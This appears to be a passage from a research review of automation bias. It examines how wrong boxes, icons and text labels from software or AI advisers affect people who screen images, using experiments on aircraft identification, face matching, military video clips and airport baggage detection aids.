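| Look out for any software error | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Look out for wrong boxes | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Look out for missed Ts | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Telling participants to look out for Ts the software had missed didn't work. They found more of them when told that pictures without a T mattered most. Matzen and colleagues think these participants checked more carefully that pictures with no box were empty, and so found the missed Ts. A general warning about software errors also worked better than a general request to be accurate, for both wrong boxes and missed Ts.

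Matzen and colleagues point to a similar result in medicine. Kunar and Watson warned people searching for cancers that software marks might lead them to miss some, but the warning had little effect. People did better on the wrongly marked images only when told not to use the marks at all. A line in a training manual saying that the software sometimes misses things is therefore unlikely to help an analyst notice a lorry that the software missed.

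### A tank icon over a house

In the T-and-L experiments, a box on the wrong shape was the less harmful error. An older experiment, with a set-up closer to the school bus case, found the opposite. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 people to click on every tank in a series of simulated grassland scenes. Software was meant to help by placing a small picture of a tank above each one. For about half the participants, the software's errors were tanks with no icon. For the rest, every tank had an icon, but so did some houses. The share of correct annotations ranged from 25 to 100 per cent.

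When the software left tanks unmarked, people never did worse than they did without it. They searched for longer and found the tanks themselves. But when it put icons over houses, people missed more of the real tanks, even though those tanks were all correctly marked. Fairly few false icons were enough to make them do worse than they did without the software. Compared with the other group, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't one. The harm was greatest for distant objects, which were the hardest for people to check themselves.

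People also spent less time on a scene the more false icons it had. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter made them give up. Some of the drop may simply reflect having fewer tanks to click on. In the worst condition, nine scenes held 27 marked houses and only nine tanks, while the other group had 36 tanks. But that can't explain why people missed a larger share of the tanks that were there, so some loss of effort or attention seems likely.

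The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different harms. Matzen and colleagues measured whether a wrong box made people report a T in a picture that had none, so there was no real target to miss. Monfort and colleagues measured whether false icons made people miss real targets elsewhere in the scene. The tanks also stood in the open and were fairly easy to find, whereas people without help missed a quarter of the Ts. Monfort and colleagues say that unmarked targets might become the worse problem in a harder search.

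Drone imagery has many small, partly hidden objects, so both harms could occur in one frame. The analyst could miss the lorry because it has no box, and the wrong box on the bus could make that more likely.

The two groups trusted the software about equally, although one did far worse with it. People may not notice that an annotation is harming their search, so asking screeners whether they find a tool helpful won't necessarily reveal the problem.

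### Online workers and trained screeners

None of the people searching for Ts or tanks was a professional screener. The tank-spotters were psychology students and online workers, and Matzen and colleagues say that their own participants had little reason to try hard. The experiments give some indication of how much this matters. Experiment 2 accepted only workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, which rewards consistently good work, while the later experiments did not require it. With boxes that were 90 per cent correct, the master workers caught 89 per cent of the wrong boxes and found 52 per cent of the unmarked Ts. Participants in Experiment 4 who saw the same mixture of errors, and were simply asked to classify all pictures correctly, caught 55 per cent of the wrong boxes and found 30 per cent of the unmarked Ts.

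The type of participant therefore greatly changed the size of the effects, but unmarked targets remained harder than wrong boxes. That ordering is a safer guide to professional work than any of the percentages. Training might well help screeners reject a wrong box, because they know what a military lorry looks like from above. It helps less with an unmarked lorry, because they have to look at it before they can recognise it.

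The comparison with unaided search may also exaggerate how much boxes make people miss unmarked targets, because the groups with boxes may have included more careless people. Matzen and colleagues removed anyone who scored below 60 per cent overall. In Experiment 1, this rule and an attention check removed 21 of 58 people, many of whom had been clicking at random. Once there were boxes, a careless participant could pass by following them, since even boxes that were 50 per cent correct would have given a score of 67. The master workers are the fairer comparison, and they still found fewer unmarked Ts than unaided people did. However, at the 90 per cent level, each of them was shown only four unmarked Ts.

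Other features of the experiments probably make the problem look smaller than it is in real screening. A T was present in 60 per cent of the pictures, while nearly every bag at an airport is harmless. Baggage officers therefore get much more practice at accepting images with no box. Participants also finished within an hour. Monfort and colleagues argue that even highly motivated soldiers can't sustain close attention indefinitely, and that software that keeps marking the wrong things will tire them sooner. Trials with trained baggage officers are a better test of these points than experiments with letters or simulated tanks.

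The two search experiments also measured attention indirectly, through answers and response times. They didn't record eye movements, so they can't show whether a person who missed a T never looked at it (a failure at level 1 of situation awareness) or looked at it and took it for an L (a failure at level 2).

### What a word adds to a box

The blue boxes and tank icons always meant the same thing, whereas a printed class name gives the analyst something more specific to look for. According to psychologist Gary Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, a word activates the visual features that go with it, so someone who has just heard "hat" is briefly better at picking out hat-like shapes. "Military transport" might similarly make the analyst more alert to big wheels and a high, boxy body, both of which the school bus has. The label would then act between levels 1 and 2, on the features the analyst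 picks out as evidence of what the vehicle is.

Words can greatly affect how people interpret pictures that are hard to make out. Frugarello, Rusconi and Job (2024), in *The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search*, cite research on photographs reduced to black and white patches, which most people can't interpret at first. Viewers who were given the object's name were about 16 times as accurate as those asked to name it freely, and a broader category name made them nearly four times as accurate. Those names were correct, so the result shows how much a word can help. A wrong name could plausibly do harm when a screener views a blurred drone image, which is similarly open to interpretation, but that is an inference.

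Frugarello and colleagues tested how category names affect a search. They analysed data from 186 Italian-speaking volunteers, who were given a category name and then had up to three seconds to decide whether a display of 12 objects contained a member of that category. The three categories were garments, "proper weapons" such as guns and daggers, and "improper weapons", which are everyday objects such as hammers and scissors that can also injure someone. Participants heard and read the name, read it while hearing white noise, only heard it, or only read it. The white noise was a control, because any sound might make people more alert, even a meaningless one.

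| Format of the category name | Mean response time when a target was present | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Heard and read | 1,026 ms | 2.50 |
| Read, with white noise | 1,081 ms | 2.34 |
| Heard only | 1,125 ms | 2.13 |
| Read only | 1,171 ms | 2.10 |

People were fastest and had the highest sensitivity when they both heard and read the name. In the researchers' planned comparison across all displays, people responded 39 milliseconds faster with the spoken word than with white noise. The spoken word made no reliable difference when no target was present. Frugarello and colleagues conclude that it mainly helped people pick out possible members of the category, rather than dismiss other objects.

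The meaning of the spoken word accounts for less than half of the gain in sensitivity (d′). Adding a voice to the written name raised d′ by 0.40, but adding meaningless noise instead raised it by 0.24. When a target was present, the voice saved 55 milliseconds compared with noise, which hardly matters to an analyst who has several seconds per frame.

For improper weapons, hearing the spoken name did not reliably help more than hearing noise. The researchers suggest that the category calls up two conflicting uses, since a hammer is primarily a tool and only sometimes a weapon. "Military transport" can be a similar category. It covers purpose-built army lorries, which look alike, and requisitioned buses, which don't. The label may prepare the analyst quite well for the lorries but poorly for the buses.

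Unlike in the bus example, people in the experiment were given the name before the picture, so they knew what to search for. No name was attached to a particular object, and no object had a false name. Every trial included some kind of name, so the experiment didn't measure how people would have searched without one. The results support the claim that category words help people find members of the category, but they can't show that a bus looks more military with "military transport" printed above it. Frugarello and colleagues also note that researchers still disagree about how far language changes perception at all.

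The researchers suggest that a category name which people both hear and read might suit baggage X-ray screening, because an officer given the word "weapon" knows what kind of thing to look for without focusing on one object. But they want more research first, since officers search real bags for several categories at once. A label on a box, by contrast, appears on one object and names one class, so it could narrow the search in the way they hope a general cue would avoid.

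### From one label to the whole scene

The analyst still has to interpret the small figures at the roadside. They are probably children if the vehicle is a school bus, but they could be soldiers waiting to board if it is a military transport. If the analyst accepts the label and takes them for soldiers, the scene seems to confirm the label, because one would expect soldiers beside a military vehicle. The analyst may think there are two pieces of evidence when the second depends entirely on the first. This would be a failure at level 2 of situation awareness. At level 3, the analyst would then expect soldiers to board the vehicle.

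This account is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Participants reported whether a T, a tank, a weapon or a civilian was present, not what was going on in the picture. Even the window task in the Army study, which the researchers described as a measure of situation awareness, only required soldiers to notice and report a person, so it measured level 1.

The same study does offer some indirect evidence that expectations can decide how people interpret an ambiguous picture. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy camouflage patterns in different proportions. Participants mistook friendly soldiers for enemies in 31 per cent of trials and enemies for friends in 15 per cent, and neither highlight changed this. The bias towards "enemy" appeared when the patterns were mixed and reversed slightly when the pattern was pure. Participants were guarding a checkpoint and expected attackers,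 though no label had told them that the approaching man was an enemy.

In signal detection terms, they may have lowered their criterion because letting an enemy through seemed worse than shooting a friend, without ever seeing the friendly soldiers as hostile. A "military transport" label could likewise change what the bus looks like to the analyst or make the analyst readier to report a target. A clear picture should weaken either effect, so the label would have more influence on how the analyst judges the distant figures, which are only a few pixels high, than the yellow bus.

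Researchers could test this by showing different groups the same frame with the label "school bus", with "military transport" or with no label, and then asking what the figures at the roadside are doing and what will happen next. If the answers about the figures differed between groups, the label would have affected how people understood objects it didn't name. The researchers could then correct the label and ask about the figures again, because an analyst who changes "military transport" to "school bus" may have already recorded the children at the roadside as soldiers, and nothing on the screen would prompt them to correct that too.

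## How often do people accept a wrong label?

If the software labels a school bus "military transport", some analysts will enter "military transport". Researchers can find out how many of them the label misled by comparing answers given with and without labels, or by asking people to answer first, then showing them the software's answer and letting them change their own.

Experiments of both kinds have found rates ranging from no detectable effect to about a third. The rates vary partly because the people and tasks differed, and partly because the researchers used different denominators.

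### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones.

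In each real round, a participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. A "team member" then offered an answer, "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change their own. The team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. In about one round in nine, the participant got no advice and no chance to revise.

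People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the 80,158 rounds with advice. This figure includes people who corrected a mistake, so it isn't the rate at which they accepted wrong labels. It also covers the many rounds in which the advice agreed with them and they had no reason to change. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right at random, it should have agreed with them about half the time. If hardly anyone switched after agreement, people switched in nearly half of all disagreements.

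Participants had some reason to accept the AI's advice. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice planes correctly, and guessing would have given 2.5. They had no way of knowing that the AI's answers were random, so they could reasonably think it might do better than they did. Participants who got every practice plane wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

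Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied what people knew about AI. They combined quiz answers, exposure to the subject and experience with AI tools into an index of AI background. After AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with middle scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compared this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

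A switch could be a correction, so the curve alone doesn't show that beginners rely on AI too much. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. People switching blindly would achieve about 50 per cent, so those with more background seem to have chosen better when to follow the advice. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions, so there is little data at the top of the scale.

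### Nine per cent of what?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where enough of the plane was visible for participants to check the answer against a guide. The survey group followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516).

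Those totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. Each of the 702 people had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 easier rounds with advice. People can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong, so the rate per wrong label must be about twice as high. The paper's regression, which covers only those rounds, confirms this. It predicts rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

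Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong and agreed with the wrong advice, so they had no correct answer to give up. Kahn and colleagues don't report how often people abandoned a correct first answer, but a rough estimate is possible. If members of the public first answered correctly in between half and three-quarters of these rounds, they gave up 24 to 36 per cent of those correct answers. If the cadets did as well as they had during practice, they gave up about 10 per cent.

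| What the wrong switches are divided by | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| The same rounds, if the first answer was correct (estimate) | 24–36% | about 10% |

The middle row is the best measure of how often a wrong label leads to a wrong result. The bottom row better fits the analyst who has already recognised the school bus.

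The paper's overall switching rates are harder to reconcile. Its tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, out of the 6,254 and 2,072 rounds that included advice. The text gives 11.6 and 6.5 per cent without stating a denominator. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, doesn't explain the difference, because it would lower the table figures only to about 20 and 12 per cent. The text also reports that cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. These two figures are on the same basis as the 6.5 per cent, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 14 per cent in the table.

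Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This count seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and kept their answer in 229. If their first answer was right in 77 per cent of the 258 rounds, as in practice, they already agreed with the software in about 199 of the 229. That would leave about 30 real rejections out of 59 opportunities, which is still a high rate but based on very few decisions.

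### Did training protect the cadets?

The cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was said to be, but hardly at all to whether it was a person or an algorithm. The matched public switched about equally often whatever the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Paying attention to testing is sensible in a real job, where a well-tested adviser should be more reliable, but it couldn't have helped in the experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other.

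West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they knew more about it than the public did. About 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while in the matched public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

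In the regression, only membership of the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice. AI background and trust in AI did not, so the regression doesn't support the conclusion that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The curve from the larger survey can't show this either, because it describes all switching, not just the acceptance of wrong advice.

The gap between the cadets and the matched public may partly reflect the cadets' greater skill at recognising aeroplanes. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice planes correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, and people who can identify a plane themselves have less need of advice. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice planes are a crude measure of skill, so differences in skill could still explain some of it. The practice scores are also evidence against Horowitz and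 Kahn's earlier assumption that members of the public would perform this task much as military personnel do.

The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the public came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a small amount of course credit. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. To do that, they would have to randomly assign some cadets to a course and test everyone afterwards. Until someone does that, an agency has at least as much reason to train its screeners to recognise vehicles as to teach them how AI works.

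### Text labels that made no difference

The Australian Army's research centre published an experiment closer to the school bus example, with text labels on the picture itself. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked trainee officers to act as gunners, operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched video clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a person, and could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip finish. They were supposed to shoot if the person produced a firearm and hold fire if the object was harmless.

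In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct text label, an incorrect one or none. Fifty-four trainees watched clear clips, and the labels had no effect. The researchers suspected the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 people.

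Labels again had no significant effect in any of the researchers' four statistical models, one for each series at each level of clarity. The object mattered much more. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the model of the clear clips predicted 93.7 per cent correct decisions when the object was a rifle and 32.1 per cent when it was a camera. For the blurred clips, the figures were 87.3 and 19.6 per cent. The camera had an unusual shape, and most participants apparently took it for a weapon.

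The paper's text describes the participants as hesitant to shoot, because they were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. That contradicts the model, in which they mostly shot the person with the camera. The percentages make more sense if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the participants' decisions to hold fire were right, but only 68.9 per cent of their shots. If so, their main error was shooting people who held something harmless.

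A correct label could have helped most on the camera, but the models estimate one average effect of labels across both objects in a series. The rifle clips, where nearly everyone was right anyway, would dilute an effect limited to the camera. Labels also had little room to help in the second series, because participants made the correct decision in most of its clips.

### Could 27 people have revealed an effect?

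Each trainee saw 12 clips, six from each series, so the models for the blurred clips use 162 decisions each, or about 54 with each kind of label. Two kinds of label would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Combining the two series doubles the number of decisions and reduces the detectable difference to about 17 points. For the clear clips, with twice as many people, the detectable difference is about 11 points. These figures are approximate because several decisions by one person carry less information than the same number by different people, while comparing each person with themselves can make a test more sensitive.

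For the blurred rifle clips, the model predicted 87.3 per cent correct decisions with an incorrect label and 69.6 per cent with no label. Even this unexpected difference of nearly 18 points wasn't statistically significant.

Across all the blurred clips, participants were right 72.2 per cent of the time with incorrect labels, 69.4 per cent with correct ones and 66.7 per cent with none. (The paper reports these figures for the first series, but they match the average for both series together.) The sample is too small to tell whether this order is due to chance. A wrong label could still lower accuracy by several percentage points, but a very large effect is unlikely, at least under the experiment's conditions.

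Those conditions made the labels easy to disregard. About half of the labels participants saw were wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Participants had already been briefed on the limits of AI target recognition. Twenty seconds was also long enough for people to make up their own minds, and some found the clips slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use software that is right about 80 per cent of the time, in scenes with more people and less time to decide. Their earlier pilot study had suggested that labels do have some influence.

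Participants often felt that the labels affected them. When a blurred clip had an incorrect label, they reported a negative effect in 45 per cent of cases and a positive effect in 22 per cent. The researchers think people rated a label positively when it agreed with what they already believed. If so, these reports show how welcome the label was but can't show whether it changed the decision.

### Two faces and the word "same"

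In an identity check, the label is a judgement of whether two pictures show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of unfamiliar faces. They analysed the answers of the 343 who also judged some easy pairs of celebrities correctly. With no time limit, volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how certain they were that each pair showed the same person or different people.

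One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label on each page, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one, presented as the decision of a computer or of another person. The researchers made two versions of the booklet with the labels reversed, so every pair appeared with both labels.

| Label on the page | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
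|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

When images of two different people were labelled "same person", volunteers judged them to be the same person 25 per cent of the time. They made the same error 19 per cent of the time with no label, so the label accounts for about six errors in every 100 such pairs. When images of the same person were wrongly labelled "different people", the label caused volunteers to reject about four more true matches per 100 pairs.

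The labels clearly changed how readily people said "same" (their criterion), but Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in how well people told matching from non-matching faces (their sensitivity). An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. The new result counts against that explanation, because less attention should reduce sensitivity. However, estimated sensitivity was slightly lower for pairs labelled "same person", and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a small loss.

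Before the task, 18 per cent of those asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with only 8 per cent of those asked about computers. Yet people's answers shifted almost equally whether the label was said to come from other people or from a computer. The effect may therefore have little to do with AI itself. A colleague's note on the image of the bus could influence the analyst as much as the software's label does.

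The average shift between the two labels was small, at 0.39 of a point on the seven-point scale, and would matter mostly for pairs people were undecided about. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, labels influenced people who had been told to ignore them.

### The results on one scale

Much of the apparent disagreement between these experiments disappears when all their results are expressed as extra errors per 100 wrong labels. The baseline is unlabeled pictures for faces and video clips, and each person's own first answer for aircraft.

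| Experiment | Extra errors per 100 wrong labels | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, matched public | 18 | 15 to 21 |
| Aircraft, West Point cadets | 8 | 4 to 12 |
| Faces wrongly labelled "same person" | 6 | 1 to 11 |
| Faces wrongly labelled "different people" | 4 | −1 to 9 |
| Shoot or hold fire, clear clips | 2 | −6 to 10 |
| Shoot or hold fire, blurred clips | −6 | −18 to 7 |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and those for faces and clips are approximate, based on the published percentages. Given these ranges, the Australian trainees may have responded to wrong labels about as much as the West Point cadets did, so the lack of a significant effect in one experiment doesn't contradict the effect in the other. Only the public in the aircraft experiment clearly differed from the other groups.

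The aircraft figures are probably somewhat too high. Some people change their answers when given a second chance, even without advice. The participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers, so there is no baseline rate of revision to subtract.

### What makes people give way

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why people accept wrong labels more often in some than in others. Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence, and some suggest that picture quality matters. In the nine-country survey, people switched 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds always came last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the adviser could also have contributed.

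Similarly, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's decision about a face influenced people more when a mask covered part of it. So a wrong label is probably more dangerous on a blurred image of a bus than on a clear one.

Time pressure can also make people rely more on automated advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. They were told, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Overall, its advice improved accuracy at every viewing time, and most of all when people had seen the faces only briefly. When the system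 was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy at all three viewing times.

The faces disappeared before participants gave their first answer, so anyone who doubted the system's decision couldn't look again. A border officer usually can. Each participant also saw only two wrong decisions at each speed. In an earlier version with easier faces, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant, probably because most people were already right without help. Time pressure seems to make people rely on the advice more, though a label can have an effect without it, as Howard and colleagues found with untimed volunteers.

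In the nine-country survey, telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. The Australian trainees' own experience with the software may have mattered more. They could often see that a label was wrong, and then discounted later ones. People judging obscured aircraft or unfamiliar faces couldn't check the advice this way, so they could follow it without finding out that it was right only half the time. Screeners' distrust may therefore depend more on how easily they can see the software's errors than on how often it makes them.

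Accepting fewer labels isn't a good aim in itself. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a person who accepted every decision the system made would have scored 92.3 per cent, and the average participant scored lower than that even with the system's advice. Hua and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people failed to reach 100 per cent with a system that was never wrong, and in which those who trusted the software more made better use of it. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a person and a system can outperform either one alone only if the person corrects the system's errors and defers to it when they have made an error themselves. The few experiments on face matching suggest that people fall well short of this.

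Answering before seeing the label does not prevent people from accepting a wrong one. Participants in both aircraft studies and in Hua and colleagues' experiment answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. The people who compared labelled faces saw the label from the start and were affected less than members of the public in the aircraft studies. But these tasks also differed in many other ways, and none of the experiments compared the two orders directly. Answering first may still help, and it at least leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the software's advice.

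Most of these experiments also assigned wrong labels without regard to which pictures real software gets wrong. Hua and colleagues came closer to practice by placing the errors on the pairs of faces that a real network was least certain about. Howard and colleagues point out that the same features of a face may mislead both people and algorithms, which would make some of the software's errors especially hard for a person to catch. Where that is so, screeners could accept more wrong labels at work than participants did in experiments with randomly placed errors. By contrast, software may easily make the school bus error, but a person with a clear picture and a few seconds to look has a good chance of catching it.

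## What has airport baggage screening shown about AI alarms?

Few participants in the experiments described so far check images for a living, but researchers have also tested more than 300 airport baggage officers with software that draws a red box around a possible threat. The officers cleared most of the bags that the software flagged by mistake, but in some tests they also cleared about half of the bags in which it had correctly marked an explosive.

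### Fifteen seconds per bag

Many checkpoint machines show the officer each bag from two viewpoints about 90 degrees apart. The officer looks for guns, knives and bombs with the help of the software, known as a detection aid. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports limit this to 15 seconds. The officer then clears the bag or sends it to a secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it.

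In this arrangement, which researchers call on-screen alarm resolution, the officer judges whether each alarm is right. The alternative is an automated decision, in which every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the officer thinks of the image. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that airports in most countries use the automated decision. CASRA is a Swiss research centre that also supplies training software to border agencies. Its chairman, Adrian Schwaninger, co-wrote the papers on all the experiments described below, so this evidence comes largely from one group of collaborators.

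Officers see very few real threats. Airports add simulated ones by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and by sending testers through with dummy bombs. Even then, only 2 to 4 per cent of images contain anything prohibited, and only 1 to 2 per cent contain a real or simulated explosive.

### Alarms that officers can and can't check by eye

CASRA distinguishes aids that detect explosives by their material from aids that detect guns and knives by their shape. An officer who sees a box around a supposed knife can look for a blade. Trained officers are also good at recognising the parts of a complete bomb: a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them.

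A bare explosive has none of a bomb's other parts and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. It is still dangerous, because someone could carry it through the checkpoint and assemble the bomb afterwards. When the aid puts a box around such a lump, the officer can see it clearly and still have little idea whether the alarm is right.

When an AI labels an ordinary school bus "military transport", the label resembles an alarm for a knife, because a person can check it against the bus's paint and windows. If an army may have requisitioned the bus, the label is more like an alarm for a bare explosive, because the outside of the bus doesn't show who is in it.

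### Who benefits from the box

An aid can raise detection only for items that the officer would otherwise miss, so its benefit depends on the officer's skill and on how hard the item is to see. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) tested officers at two international airports. Experienced officers detected complete bombs well without help, and the aid improved their detection only of bare explosives. Officers with less than a year in the job detected both substantially better with the aid.

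Experienced officers gained even less from an aid when they were looking for guns and knives. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified officers with 31 students (one later excluded). Half of each group could use an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. It raised an alarm for every bag with a weapon, but sometimes it drew a box around the wrong object or flagged a harmless bag. The students' sensitivity (d′) was 1.15 without the aid and 1.49 with it. The officers' was 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

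The officers with the aid did call more bags suspicious. Their average criterion was 0.17, against 0.43 for the officers without it. Together with the values of d′, that corresponds to finding about 84 per cent of the weapons instead of 76, and wrongly stopping about 9 per cent of harmless bags instead of 6. (The paper's discussion describes the shift in the opposite direction, but its own figures show greater readiness to say "target".)

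These officers followed 76 per cent of the alarms and accepted 96 per cent of the "no target" messages, both higher rates than the students'. The experiment was small, with 15 officers in each group, and three of those offered the aid never switched it on. It also used grey images, and half the bags contained a weapon. A modest benefit for experienced officers could therefore have gone unnoticed.

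People without training seem to gain most from being shown exactly where an item is. In Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (2018), 140 participants looked for prohibited items with different kinds of support or none. They detected items better and faster when a cue marked the item itself than when it indicated only that the bag contained one. More reliable aids also improved results.

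### Why officers ignore true alarms

In their 2020 experiment, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*) gave 122 officers either one of three simulated aids for detecting explosives or no aid. The first resembled the aids then in use. The second gave fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third imitated a policy of switching the first one on for only a quarter of bags. The figures come from CASRA's account of the experiment.

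| Simulated aid | Explosives marked | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Alarms officers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Officers followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true. How often they followed an aid's alarms depended more on its precision (the share of its alarms that were true) than on how many explosives it could find. The first of the aids found four times as many explosives as the third, but officers followed its alarms no more often.

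Screeners using the first of the three aids followed its true alarms more often than its false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. They cleared most of its false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags to be searched as users of the other two aids did. But they ignored about half of its true alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms stop responding to real ones.

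A likely explanation is that false alarms raise the officer's criterion. After clearing a long run of marked bags that held only boxed chocolate or cheese, for example, an officer wants more evidence before sending the next one to be searched. The wires and detonator of a complete bomb can provide that evidence, and officers in this experiment found 79 to 88 per cent of complete bombs, depending on the aid. A bare explosive has neither, so however carefully the officer looks, it gets cleared along with the false alarms.

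Precision would be much lower at a real checkpoint. If 15 bags in 1,000 contained an explosive, nearly all of them simulated, the first aid would mark 13 of these and about 197 harmless bags, a precision of 6 per cent. The figures in the table imply that explosives were about six times as common in the experiment. If officers at work also followed alarms only as often as the alarms were correct, they would follow about one in 16. The experiment didn't test this, and officers who recognise a complete bomb would presumably stop the bag anyway.

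A missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search, so an officer shouldn't let a bag through just because its alarm is probably false, even if that seems sensible when a queue is waiting. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger recommend clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of an aid's alarms are true. With 15 explosives in 1,000 bags, an aid that marked 86 per cent of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.3 per cent for half its alarms to be true. In practice, their recommendation therefore covers nearly every explosives aid.

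### Bombs hidden in laptops

With modern aids, some airports can let passengers leave laptops in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. To test how this affects officers, Huegli and colleagues hid bombs, guns and knives in laptops and other electrical goods, such as water kettles. They tested 100 officers and analysed the results of 98. One group saw the electronics in separate trays without an aid, a second saw the same trays with an aid, and a third had the aid but saw the electronics inside packed bags.

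Each officer judged 384 images, of which 16 contained a bomb. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs (a hit rate of 75 per cent) and 34 of the 368 images without a bomb (a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent). The last row of the table follows from the other results.

| With the aid | Electronics in trays | Electronics in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
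| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found | about 54% | about 39% |

Officers with the aid found more bombs in the trays than officers without it, but they also stopped nearly twice as many harmless items. Both groups found far fewer bombs than the 75 per cent that the aid had marked. Knives and guns, which the aid wasn't designed to detect, remained easy to find.

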